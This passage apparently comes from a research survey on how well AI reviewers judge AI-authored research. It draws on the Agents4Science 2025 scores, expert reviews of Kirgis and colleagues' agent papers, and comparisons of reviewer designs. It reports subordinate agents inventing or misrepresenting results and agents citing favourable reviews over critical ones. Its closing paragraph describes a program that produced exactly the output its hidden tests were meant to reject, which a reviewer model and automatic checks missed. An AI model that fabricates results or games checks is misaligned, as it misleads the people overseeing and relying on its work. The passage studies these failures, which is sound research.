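Agents4Science 2025 tested AI review on papers written mainly by AI. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

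The three models differed widely in how strictly they scored papers. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.2, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.48. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.9 for GPT-5. The organisers had tuned the reviewers' instructions to match human scores on earlier conference papers, rather than to find flaws.

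Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless". The human reviewer noticed that the paper's analysis did not fully cover the three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results. Incomplete results are one of the few signs of selective reporting that can appear in a paper. Bianchi and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5 or Claude also noticed the gap. AI reviewers also caught real errors at the conference. All three found that one submission's abstract contradicted its results.

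The jailbreak-detection paper from Trehan and Chopra's pipeline received scores of 4, 6 and 4 from the AI reviewers and 4 from the human expert. The AI reviewer that gave it a 6 identified no significant weaknesses. The human expert objected that the paper had not tested stronger defences or explored an alternative method, and one of the other AI reviewers raised similar points. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit. People had pointed out its degenerate outputs before the review, so the reviewers saw a version that human judgement had improved.

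Human experts read only papers that the AI panel had scored highly, so the conference shows how many weak papers the panel passed to them, but not how many sound ones it rejected.

### When the experts had studied the same question

Experts who had already worked on the same questions reviewed the agents' two papers for Kirgis and colleagues. They rejected both, giving one a 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). The automated reviewer mostly returned "weak reject".

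From the finished paper alone, that reviewer found most of the problems the experts raised, such as hand-picked personality traits and a possibly circular measure. The match was incomplete because one expert complained that the training data were small and poorly justified, while the reviewer's criticism that Kirgis and colleagues list beside it is that the result was almost true by definition.

The experts also identified which problems were fatal. The agents listed the choice of data, which the experts considered among the most damaging flaws, but treated it as about as important as the many minor complaints in their reviews. David Africa, one of the experts, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". To someone who has spent months on a question, a strange choice of experiment suggests that the authors tried other things first.

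The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. An outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though their other reviewers had been much more critical.

Critic agents inside the team did better with a narrower job. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Checking a claimed result against a file is much easier than deciding whether an experiment was worth running.

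The experts may have preferred their own approach. Both papers were bad, so the automated reviewer's consistent rejections do not show that it would accept a good one.

### Which differences between reviewer and investigator help

Giving the reviewer more evidence has the best support. Luo and colleagues' auditor did far better with logs and code than with the paper alone, using the same model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also supports this. Papers by three coding agents scored 0.42 to 0.86 points lower under a review that included the run files than under another automated review, although the two reviews may have differed in other ways.

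Khullar and colleagues showed that a fresh context helps a model judge its own short patches, but its benefit for whole investigations is mostly an assumption. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) used AI reviewers with fresh contexts to check the experimental designs, but acknowledges that it did not compare these reviewers with human ones or measure whether they agreed with one another.

Giving a reviewer a different task can help when the task makes it produce new evidence, as when Huang's agents recalculated published results. Kaddour and colleagues had mixed results when they only told a reviewer to look for bugs.

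The evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. It comes mainly from tests on short questions, where using a model from another developer reduced shared errors somewhat in one study and not at all in another. An experiment could test the practice directly by giving reviewer models from several developers the same flawed investigations, with the same files and instructions.

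A reviewing agent can miss flaws even when it is a different model and has access to the raw records. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude models designed, ran and wrote up a set of studies. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed each report, with access to the raw records and instructions to rerun the analysis and check every sentence. Both this review and the project's automatic checks missed one flaw. Claude found it later while reading a sheet of cases, when it noticed that a program returned exactly the output its hidden tests were supposed to reject.
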